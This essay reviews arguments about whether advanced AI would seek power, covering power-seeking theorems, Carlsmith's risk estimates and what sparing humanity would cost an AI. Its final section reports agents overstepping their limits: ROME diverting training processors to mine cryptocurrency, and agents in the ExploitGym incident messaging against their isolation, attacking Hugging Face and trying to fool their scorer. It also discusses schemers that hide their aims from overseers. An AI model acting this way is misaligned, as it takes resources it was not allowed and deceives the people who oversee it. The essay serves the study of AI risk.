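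Keeping options open also differs from taking resources from people. Turner and colleagues note that a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break it straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. Killing people might similarly reduce a machine's options, because it couldn't reverse that choice later. But people who can switch the machine off threaten all its other options. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

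The count also depends on how the model describes the world. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If A at the fork becomes a Dreamland with four end states, four of the seven end states are in Dreamland, so most goals (four in seven) favour going there.

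Thorstad draws a dilemma from this. If the result is right, developers can remove the danger by telling machines about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that all the dreams are much alike and value them about equally, we can't predict what the agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown fails too. A defender could answer that machines will have goals about the outside world, so they will care more about differences there than about differences between dreams. That is plausible for a machine trained to run factories, but it assumes something about which goals machines will have, and the theorems are general because they make no such assumption.

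Thorstad also doubts that the rearranged goals tell us much about an agent that doesn't have them. Someone who could help an old woman across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffle the values that person gives to the four outcomes, three quarters of the results favour a crime, the same proportion that favours going right at the fork. This does not make a crime likely, because upbringing doesn't shape people's values at random. Thorstad argues that a superintelligence that had learned anything about morality would be no more likely to pick a terrible outcome merely because there are many of them.

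The comparison with a well-raised person assumes that training gives machines something like a decent upbringing. But Thorstad is right that counting goals isn't enough to make a forecast without some account of how training selects among them.

### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the argument does not depend on an agent finding the best policy, which no real machine does in a complicated world. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that sends an agent left has three distinct rearrangements that send it right, at least three times as many settings send it right as left. The settings may be the agent's goal, the rewards its developers use in training, or something as simple as a number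 from 1 to 6 that the agent looks up in a table.

The result even covers an agent that picks an end state at random. Such an agent goes to the right three times in four without wanting anything. In this technical sense, agents can "tend to seek power" without having power as a goal.

Turner and Tadepalli applied the idea to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game that is hard for learning programs because rewards are rare. The first room contains a key, and a nearby room contains a sword. If developers reward the key more than the sword, an agent may stay in the first room. If they swap the rewards, it should leave, but only if training is good enough to find the sword. DQN, a learning method from 2015, could not train an agent to leave the room, so no choice of these rewards would make it leave. Go-Explore, a later method, explored much better. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that as training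 improves, most settings of the reward will produce agents that seek power in the real world.

But retargetability also helps developers. If a training method responds reliably to its settings, they can direct it toward a harmless goal, and the outcome then depends on how well they do so. Turner and Tadepalli listed an AI aligned with human interests among the cases where their results are not a reason to worry.

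By 2024 Turner thought people were misusing counting arguments. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) objects to the claim that training will probably produce "schemers", AIs that hide their real aims until they can act on them, because more possible schemers than non-schemers fit the training. Turner compared this to predicting what a neural network will learn by counting the functions that fit its training data. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems, even though almost every function that fits those examples gets nearly all the other sums wrong. Turner called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers on them.

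Turner also regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the theorems. He had thought that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward, but now thought that reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. An agent trained with rewards need not try to maximise them, so a theorem about the best policy for a reward function may not describe it. He still thought the theorems might be informative about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan. He continued to worry about people who deliberately turn AI systems into agents and give them large projects, and about competition to automate economic decisions.

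The addition example shows that what is true of most functions need not be true of most trained networks. It leaves open which goals training favours, since a network that generalises well from its training could still have learned a goal that involves gathering resources.

### Random desires

Critics of the theorems reject the assumption that an agent's desires are random. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow granted it in *Instrumental divergence* (2024) and asked what a superintelligence with random desires, whom he called Sia, would probably do. No outcome is more likely than another to please her, and how much she likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes the rest.

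If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow found three biases in her choices when she has more than two acts to choose from or will make further choices later.

The first favours acts that leave less to chance. If the strengths of her desires follow a bell curve, the spread of her possible expected utilities for an act is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

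where each p is the probability of one of the act's outcomes. An act with a certain outcome scores 1. One that could lead equally to any of four outcomes scores 1/2, because her likes and dislikes partly cancel out. The certain act is therefore more likely to be her favourite, though it is also more likely to be the one she likes least.

The second bias favours acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees ten different prizes on ten successive days and can take only one. She takes the first only if she likes it best, so nine times out of ten she waits.

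The third favours keeping her desires. Suppose that she will get prize a if she changes them, but can choose between a and b if she keeps them. There are then three different outcomes: changing her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting a, and keeping them and getting b. If her random desires are equally likely to favour each outcome, she keeps her desires two times in three, because two of the three outcomes involve keeping them.

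None of these amounts to a bias towards gathering resources or staying alive. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, which returns her to the same choice if she survives. Her bias towards options that leave her more choices later makes her more likely to play, even though she may die. That bias wouldn't clearly lead her to kill people either, because other agents tend to create decisions for her, and she might face fewer without them. Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false".

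*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, the paper argues, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. That may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent like Bostrom's RatioBot would still use its current goals to decide whether to give one up.

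Gallow also stressed that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he won't spend his life trying to become one. A machine that most wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to rearrange humanity's atoms. Some people reply that a superintelligence would sacrifice little by gathering resources. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so nobody can say how much Sia would sacrifice without knowing her desires.

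This goes too far because, as Soares pointed out, a machine that can build other machines need not choose between projects, and greater ability usually makes a project less likely to fail.

A bigger problem is that Sia's desires are too random. If she likes a world with a billion paperclips, we can't infer whether she would like one with a billion and one. Resources help with many different goals because real goals have more structure. Someone who wants more paperclips, proofs or houses can usually do better with more steel and electricity. Gallow's argument refutes the idea that instrumental convergence follows from ignorance about goals, but it doesn't settle whether the open-ended goals developers might train into machines would lead to power-seeking.

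### When agents would choose power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) tries to state precisely what is right about the idea that capable agents seek power. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy gives it a lottery, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and the agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Like Gallow, Tarsney assumes random goals, but his conditions are weaker and do not require how much an agent values one outcome to be unrelated to how much it values another.

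If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival is close to the first case, because a dead agent has only one lottery left and a living agent can usually get nearly the same lottery by doing nothing.

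Gallow had warned that such results may be trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are birthday candles if getting them requires giving nothing up. Tarsney replied that his results also imply a willingness to give something up for power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 where it is and 0.9 in a position that extends its range in every direction, but a failed attempt to get there would leave it with 0. It should try if the chance of failure is below one third.

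Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in such cases Tarsney's rankings are often inconclusive. He proved that this problem has no general solution. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two kinds of power. The power to exclude lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The power to promote lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

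| Agent | Expected utility with the power to exclude | Expected utility with the power to promote |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance at the one good outcome. Neither kind of power is more useful to both agents, so predicting which kind each will seek requires knowing something about its goals. An AI built to be easy to satisfy, as Shulman proposed, may still want power, but mainly the power to keep what it has.

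The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. A rational agent of the kind Tarsney models could do no better by its own standards than to have it, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. If a superintelligence has a good chance of getting such power, most goals will favour trying, unless the machine already expects to do very well or would lose a great deal by trying. If many machines and institutions hold one another in check, as Hanson hoped, the theory predicts much less power-seeking. Its prediction therefore depends on who is right in the old disagreement about takeoff and rivals.

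His theory also does not determine when one agent's power comes at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests, so that each has absolute power over the pizza. People and a superintelligence would probably be less accommodating, and Tarsney thinks that when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power comes at least partly at the others' expense. But this again depends on the machine wanting something that conflicts with what people want.

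### How much power

Even an agent that seeks power may not seek enough of it to endanger humanity. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are easy to run together:

- *Goal realisation:* power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit:* a wide range of agents would probably seek power.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit:* they would seek it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

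Money helps Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will pay him every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but the theorems support at most a version of the second.

Some people defend the third claim by arguing that developers will build misaligned machines. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment isn't enough. A machine that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned without threatening anyone. The argument requires machines that care far too little about whether they disempower people, or care so much about something else that it outweighs everything people would lose.

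Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, described a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives tumours to every living person to test its drugs. Thorstad put a similar request to the language model GPT-4o, which answered that it would not give people tumours because its purpose was to save lives. In another well-known case, a program that learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake. Thorstad thinks such mistakes come mostly from very simple systems, and that broader training makes them rarer.

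GPT-4o's answer is evidence that modern systems understand instructions better than Russell's machine does. It is weak evidence about what they would do with the power to carry out the plan, because, as Bostrom pointed out, a system can recognise what is good without being motivated by it. Thorstad concedes that a machine that wished to disempower people would have a reason not to say so. He concludes only that the leading arguments have not established the third claim, which may still be true.

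### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave the fullest argument that power-seeking AI could lead to catastrophe. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns AI systems that can plan and that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering, persuasion and military strategy. It does not assume a hard takeoff, a single dominant machine or an agent that maximises a utility function. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise by 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true. The table uses the shorter wording from his 2025 version.

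| Premise | Probability in the original report | Where the old question enters |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | It does not |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | It does not |
| Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Will the machine value people? |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | Will it compete with people or ignore them? |
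| This will grow until it disempowers all of humanity | 40% | Can people, other machines or the law stop it? |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | Would it be bad if machines replaced people? |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who kept his other estimates but put the third, fourth and fifth premises at 95% each would get 42%, so most of the disagreement can come from the old questions even if people agree about what will be technically possible.

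*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds the precondition that some systems will know they are AIs and whether they are in training or in use. This makes the third premise more worrying, because a system that can tell the difference could behave well while developers can still correct it, then stop once they can't.

Carlsmith defends the fourth premise by arguing that power is "extremely useful to accomplishing objectives", so a misaligned agent will generally have an incentive to gain it, other things being equal. Most of the early arguments that AI would leave humans alone, such as Brown's and Bradbury's, deny that other things are equal. Gallow's and Thorstad's objections also apply, because other incentives can outweigh this one.

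But the premise is only that *some* systems will seek power. If developers released a thousand misaligned systems, and each independently had a 0.5% chance of making a serious attempt, the chance that at least one would try is over 99%. Copies of a single model would not be independent, so they might all behave well or all behave badly. Either way, showing that a typical machine would ignore people is not enough to reject the premise.

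A single attempt might fail, however, which is why the fifth premise is separate. Carlsmith allows for many systems disempowering humanity together, even if no single system takes over. But systems with different goals might obstruct one another, as Hanson and Brown expected, and successfully aligned systems could help to stop the rest. If a thousand systems each act alone, an attempt is almost certain but may be easy to contain, whereas copies that act together are less certain to make an attempt but much harder to stop.

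Moravec could have accepted the first five premises and rejected the sixth, since he regarded the machines as humanity's worthy successors. Thorstad also mentions this way of rejecting the sixth premise, in which humanity's replacements are wiser and more numerous than people. This possibility has little effect on Carlsmith's total, because even complete certainty that the sixth premise is true would raise his original estimate only from 5.1% to 5.4%.

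## What it would cost an AI to spare humanity, and whether it would pay

An AI that gained power over people might let them live if it had to give up almost nothing to do so. Its decision would depend on how small that sacrifice was, whether anything in its goals favoured sparing people, and whether haste or fear of rivals made the sacrifice larger.

### The Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled the distance d to the Earth, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is the planet's radius. Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

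πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

The Earth's radius, R, is about 6.4 × 10^6 metres and its distance from the Sun, d, is about 1.5 × 10^11 metres, so the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If an AI built a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, it would give up less than a billionth of the energy.

People could survive on much less. In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky noted that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power every human body. Growing food takes far more power, because crops store only a little of the light that falls on them.

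| What the AI leaves for people | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| The light that falls on 2,000 square metres of cropland per person | 3 × 10^15 | 8 × 10^-12 |
| The energy that human bodies use | 8 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^-15 |

The Earth's share of the Sun's energy is still nearly 9,000 times what humanity uses. An AI with a complete Dyson sphere would lose very little by giving it up, but an AI at an early stage, with all its machines on the ground, has no other sunlight.

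An AI might also want the Sun for its matter. *On Eating the Sun*, a post from January 2025, points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that the physical limit on a computer's speed rises with the energy contained in its mass. Leaving the Sun intact would mean giving up almost all the matter in the solar system. But an AI that took the Sun apart could light the Earth with fusion reactors. If the reactors worked perfectly, giving the Earth full sunlight for a billion years would use about four trillionths of the Sun's mass.

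### Heat and delay

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares pointed out that a Dyson sphere would freeze the Earth even if the AI had no use for human bodies. Industry might make the planet too hot long before that, because the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. *Forget woke chatbots* reports that Yudkowsky warned on a *New York Times* podcast that "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense" if fusion plants and computing centres expand unchecked.

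The power that a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If the Earth absorbs power A from the Sun and industry adds power P, the temperature rises by a factor of

(1 + P/A)^(1/4)

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the heat from this directly warms the planet by only about a hundredth of a degree. If the atmosphere trapped heat as it does now, using 600 times as much energy would warm the planet by about 7°C, and 6,000 times as much would warm it by more than 50°C. An industry that started at today's level of energy use and doubled every year would reach 600 times that level in about nine years and 6,000 times in about thirteen.

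Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied beneath Soares's post, thought that climate damage from rapid industrialisation was a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. An AI could avoid that damage by moving its industry into space early, but this might slow it down. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year.

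Delay matters because the universe is expanding, and some galaxies that an AI could reach if it left today will be out of reach later. Probes travelling at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light years away, and each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, a year's delay shrinks the reachable volume by about 3 parts in 16 billion, and a month's delay by about 1.6 parts in 100 billion.

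### Early reasons to pay

An indifferent AI would not give up even a tiny share of its resources unless it got something in return. In the Mortal/Singularity Compact that Yudkowsky described in 1998, a superintelligence would give its creators a quintillionth (10^-18) of its capacity to encourage other species to build superintelligences too. Humans would live on that share until they were intelligent enough to join the superintelligences or, if they found that life was meaningless, to kill themselves.

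In March 1999 Yudkowsky returned to the idea with smaller numbers. If killing humanity would scare other species away from their own Singularities, and even one species in a septillion (10^24) could find out, he thought it "entirely logical" to use an octillionth (10^-27) of all resources to run humans. That share is a thousandth of the chance that sparing humanity makes a difference. He added that he would kill himself to free up his own share, unless that might also scare other species off.

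An octillionth of the Sun's output is about 0.4 watts, which would not keep one person alive. But if a superintelligence controlled 10^21 stars like the Sun, an octillionth of their output would be about 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The argument's weak point is the benefit, which depends on a superintelligence wanting other species to build superintelligences. That made sense on Yudkowsky's view at the time, because he expected all superintelligences to discover the same right goals. If their goals differ, each new superintelligence is a potential rival, and frightening other species out of building one might be an advantage.

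Bostrom had a simpler reason for sparing humanity. In December 1998, he wrote that the universe had room for people who refused to become software, and added, "Let's be generous." He was addressing the people who would choose a superintelligence's values, and he wanted them to include generosity.

### Soares, Christiano and the $77

Soares wrote his 2023 post to explain why an AI truly indifferent to people would kill them. He compared people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car was invented. The horses that are no longer economically useful are still around because some people enjoy having them.

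Christiano objected that Soares had not said how much an AI would gain. He guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. With so little to gain, even a very slight concern for people would be enough to save them, though a very slight dislike could doom them. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year. Christiano thought most human societies would willingly spend much more than that on things like protecting the environment or respecting gods they were pretty sure did not exist.

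Soares answered that his post was only about an AI with no concern at all for humans, and he edited it to make this clearer. Christiano accepted that such an AI might kill everyone for resources, but he thought that war between AIs, a weak AI's struggle to take over, or an AI with other preferences that conflicted with human survival was a more likely cause of death. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

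In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky disputed the view that the size of the solar system will keep the Earth safe. He compared the Earth's share of the sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss. If he did send it, his wanting to would explain the gift much better than his wealth. Even if he spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and there are far more possible things to buy. People could not count on buying the sunlight either, because comparative advantage does not guarantee that they would make better use of it than the AI would.

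The analogy is a good answer to the claim that abundance alone makes people safe, but not to Christiano's argument. If $77 would save eight billion lives, almost any billionaire would pay, because almost all of them care at least slightly whether other people live. The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI would care at all.

Yudkowsky also argued that companies would keep building AIs even after making one that wanted little. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. As in Leitl's population of machines, the easily satisfied AIs would protect the Earth only if they restrained the others.

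### The right kind of concern

Yudkowsky accepts that a very slight concern for people would be enough for an AI to spare humanity. In a 2023 question-and-answer session for the *Bankless* podcast, he said that making an AI care about people a tiny bit was "the same problem as getting it to care 100%". He compared it to building a computer system that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require somebody to write all of Windows 11.

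This comparison assumes that concern for people is complicated and that programmers must get it exactly right. Christiano thought that minds form preferences messily, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. Humans are some evidence for his view, since they came to care slightly about other animals without anybody designing them to. But they are only one example, and an AI might develop very differently.

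*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that slight concern for humans would probably take the wrong form. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences could also distort its concern for humans. Many conservationists would gladly remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly edit people.

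Most of these examples involve an AI that tries to do something for people. They are weaker objections to an AI that is merely reluctant to harm whoever is already there. A commenter on Soares's post described this reluctance as respect for boundaries. An AI that had it would not create humans or octopus people if there were none, but it would avoid harming either if they existed. It would still need a sensible idea of what counts as harm. Otherwise, it might see nothing wrong with destroying the biosphere as long as it kept everyone alive in shelters.

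*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also uses octopuses to describe a middle position. If people discovered an octopus civilisation, they probably wouldn't let it go extinct when saving it took very few resources and was completely safe. Training on human data might give AIs a similar attitude to humanity, in which case humanity would survive but have no say over most of the future.

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects it to build improved copies instead of keeping the originals, which he counts as killing people. He does not rule out a small future for humanity on an asteroid turned into a computer, or in an alien zoo. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend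 who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might just save them.

### How much concern is enough

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that keeping people physically alive would take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually be able to reach. Keeping them only as uploads might take a trillionth. He gave perhaps an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive after a takeover. They might care slightly about people themselves, or somebody else might reward them for it, such as aliens who valued human survival and would trade with the AI. Greenblatt also included trade between parties that never meet, where each acts on its prediction of what the other would do. This resembles the Compact, in which a superintelligence spares people because of how distant species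 might respond.

One reader put the chance that an AI would care about humans even slightly at no more than 10–15%. As an example of such slight care, the reader described an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Killing eight billion people would lose this AI as many points as it would gain from eight million stars. The reader concluded that it would give up a small part of the universe to avoid killing them, for instance by expanding its industry more slowly.

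But whether it would do so depends on the number of stars at stake, however small their share of the total. The AI would leave a gap in the Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach people, because it would lose less than a billionth of one star by leaving it. If there are 10^21 stars within reach, however, it would not wait a month to avoid killing people with heat, because it would lose about 16 billion stars by waiting, 2,000 times as many as it would give up to save everyone.

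By contrast, an AI that valued every doubling of its resources equally would have diminishing returns. It would accept a month's delay if it valued keeping people alive more than about a forty-billionth of a doubling. Bradbury's figures for the solar system don't settle whether a machine's goals would have diminishing returns of this kind, but the answer could decide whether an AI's slight concern for people would be enough for it to spare anyone. An AI might also refuse to weigh lives against stars at all, much as most people would not kill a neighbour for an inheritance of any size.

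### Haste and rivals

Greenblatt saw about a 20% chance that an AI would have small motives to spare humanity but that they would not be enough. One reason is that the AI might be impatient. If it values each year's results at 90% of the previous year's, a month's delay reduces the total value it expects by nearly 1%, which is more than 500 million times what it would lose that month to the expansion of the universe. Greenblatt noted that such an AI would also gain less from taking over, since a takeover takes time, and would be more willing to make a deal with people.

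He also worried that even a highly intelligent AI might never act on a very small priority. Human organisations are bad at pursuing aims that take few resources but are nearly irrelevant to everything else they do. Greenblatt thought this was unlikely to cause people's deaths, partly because AIs running a vast industrial expansion might be better able to attend to such details.

An AI could lose far more by sparing people if it were competing with other AIs. Suppose two equal AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one waits a month for people's sake, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A delay of a couple of days would barely reduce what the AIs could gain in total, but it could make one of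 them lose a war.

The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to wait together. Soares expected little drawn-out fighting in any case, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. Peace between AIs would reduce what they would lose by sparing people, but it wouldn't give any of them a reason to do it. Another commenter pointed out that AIs could agree on how to split the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

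People can be a threat even to an AI that has no rivals yet, because they might build a rival. Soares therefore doubted that an AI would leave people alone even if it had no use for their atoms. It could watch everyone or protect all its infrastructure from whatever they built next, but he thought taking people apart would probably be easier.

Guarding people may be harder than killing them, but it need not take many resources. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make the chance of serious trouble from humanity much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested giving every human several superintelligent AI police. If each person's guards needed 1,000 watts, the whole force would use about two parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output.

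This reply is strong for an AI that already controls the solar system, but much weaker for a new one that depends on human power stations and cannot yet watch every laboratory. Christiano agreed that a weak AI might find it hard to stop people from being a threat without killing them, and that it might carry out deadly threats to make them back down. The fear of a rival AI is therefore most dangerous during and shortly after the takeover.

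### How many people would die

Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He divided the risk of extinction among three causes:

| Cause | Approximate chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion, such as boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% |
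| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% |

Slight concern for people would help mainly with the first. An AI that cares about people at the level of one part in a billion will not accept a noticeably greater risk of defeat for their sake, so it might kill billions during a takeover if that improved its chances, though killing fewer might help it keep human allies. Greenblatt called his notes low-effort and very speculative, and his total depends heavily on the 85% chance of a small motive. If that chance were the sceptical reader's 10–15% instead, industrial expansion would probably kill most people.

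In 2026 John Clark Levin replied on LessWrong that the outcome would probably be more extreme, with either few deaths or near-total extinction. People who expected the oceans to boil would fight back, he argued, and they would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also argued that defences tend to hold until they collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic, for example, but deaths can rise more than tenfold once the hospitals are full. Levin gave these probabilities for superintelligence as a whole:

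- 63% that it kills less than 1% of people
- 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%
- 29% that it kills everyone, or keeps a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions

Levin calculated that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. Levin's figures produce this average if every takeover kills at least 1% of people and the intermediate ones kill half on average. Levin therefore seems to leave out takeovers in which an AI gains all power with little bloodshed and then spares nearly everyone, which is the possibility Christiano and Greenblatt take most seriously.

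The argument about resistance is strongest while people still have armies and factories that the AI does not control. Greenblatt defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, and after that human resistance could do them little harm. But Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh losses and gains so carefully. When today's models lapse into hallucinatory or malicious personas, they often defy people. A superintelligence in such a state might kill everyone even at great loss and risk to itself, however little it would have to give up to spare them.

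## Whether present AI systems reach for resources

Since 2025, researchers have been able to test these arguments on real machines by watching AI agents, which are language models that can take actions as well as write. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport describes an agent as a fairly simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, and he offers this as a mundane explanation of what people mean by AI going rogue. The explanation is accurate, but Bostrom's RatioBot was also a simple program that kept choosing its next move, and Bostrom assumed nothing more in his argument about it.

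Gaining resources, avoiding shutdown and taking from others are different behaviours, and a system can show one without the rest. The reason for the behaviour also matters, because instrumental convergence predicts that agents will gather resources as a means to other goals. A language model might instead do so because the prompt suggests it, or because it is playing a character from one of the many stories about machines in its training data.

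### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, reports what looked like a case of an AI gaining resources. While the team was building ROME, an agent for programming tasks, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the warnings recurred across several runs, at times when an agent was running code. The agent had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also connected to an outside computer in a way that can let someone control a machine remotely despite its firewall.

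ROME is small by current standards. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, it has 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and uses about 3 billion of them at a time. *Let It Flow* calls the agent's actions "instrumental side effects". Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the actions to the old warning about convergent instrumental goals, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) pointed out that cryptocurrency gives agents a way into the economy.

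The evidence about motive is much weaker than these reports suggest. *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a post on LessWrong, claimed that the agent had concluded money would help it finish its task. Readers replied that the paper reports no such reasoning. The paper notes that the task did not require mining, and it is hard to see what a programming agent would have bought with the money.

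According to a later statement from Alibaba, quoted by one reader, a model had been asked to find out why a server's processor was unusually busy, and it decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner in order to "construct a suspicious process scenario". That could explain why the mining recurred, if the team ran the same task many times, but it does not obviously explain the outside connection. It is also unclear whether ROME was responsible. *Let It Flow* describes the incident in a section on preparing training data, so another reader suspected that a larger model, which was producing examples for ROME to learn from, was responsible. The case shows that an agent can divert computers from their owner's purposes without anyone asking it to, but it is poor evidence that the agent wanted them as a means to something else.

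### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

Far more is known about the motive for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

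METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used AI to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score them, or access to it | 97 |
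| Solutions to their tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents joined mainly to understand the scorer and about 30 to find solutions or records, so few could have joined mainly for infrastructure or credentials. Two thirds of the agents had infrastructure or credentials among their goals, but nearly always as a means to passing a test. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

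This is the closest match so far to what the theory predicts. The agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were looking for something they could use. One reasoned that general-purpose capabilities could be useful to its peers, who had many different tasks. This reasoning nearly matches Bostrom's definition of a convergent instrumental value.

The agents also went after more than they needed. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they worked out how to generate the secret codes that proved success, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those codes. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. Like the machine that turns the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, they could not be sure that they had enough.

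Instrumental convergence is a thesis about how agents pursue ordinary tasks, so evidence that these agents were only trying to complete their task would support it. The test told them to hack something, but they often recognised that they were going beyond the test. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The setting limits how far the result generalises, since an agent that can complete its task has less reason to look elsewhere.

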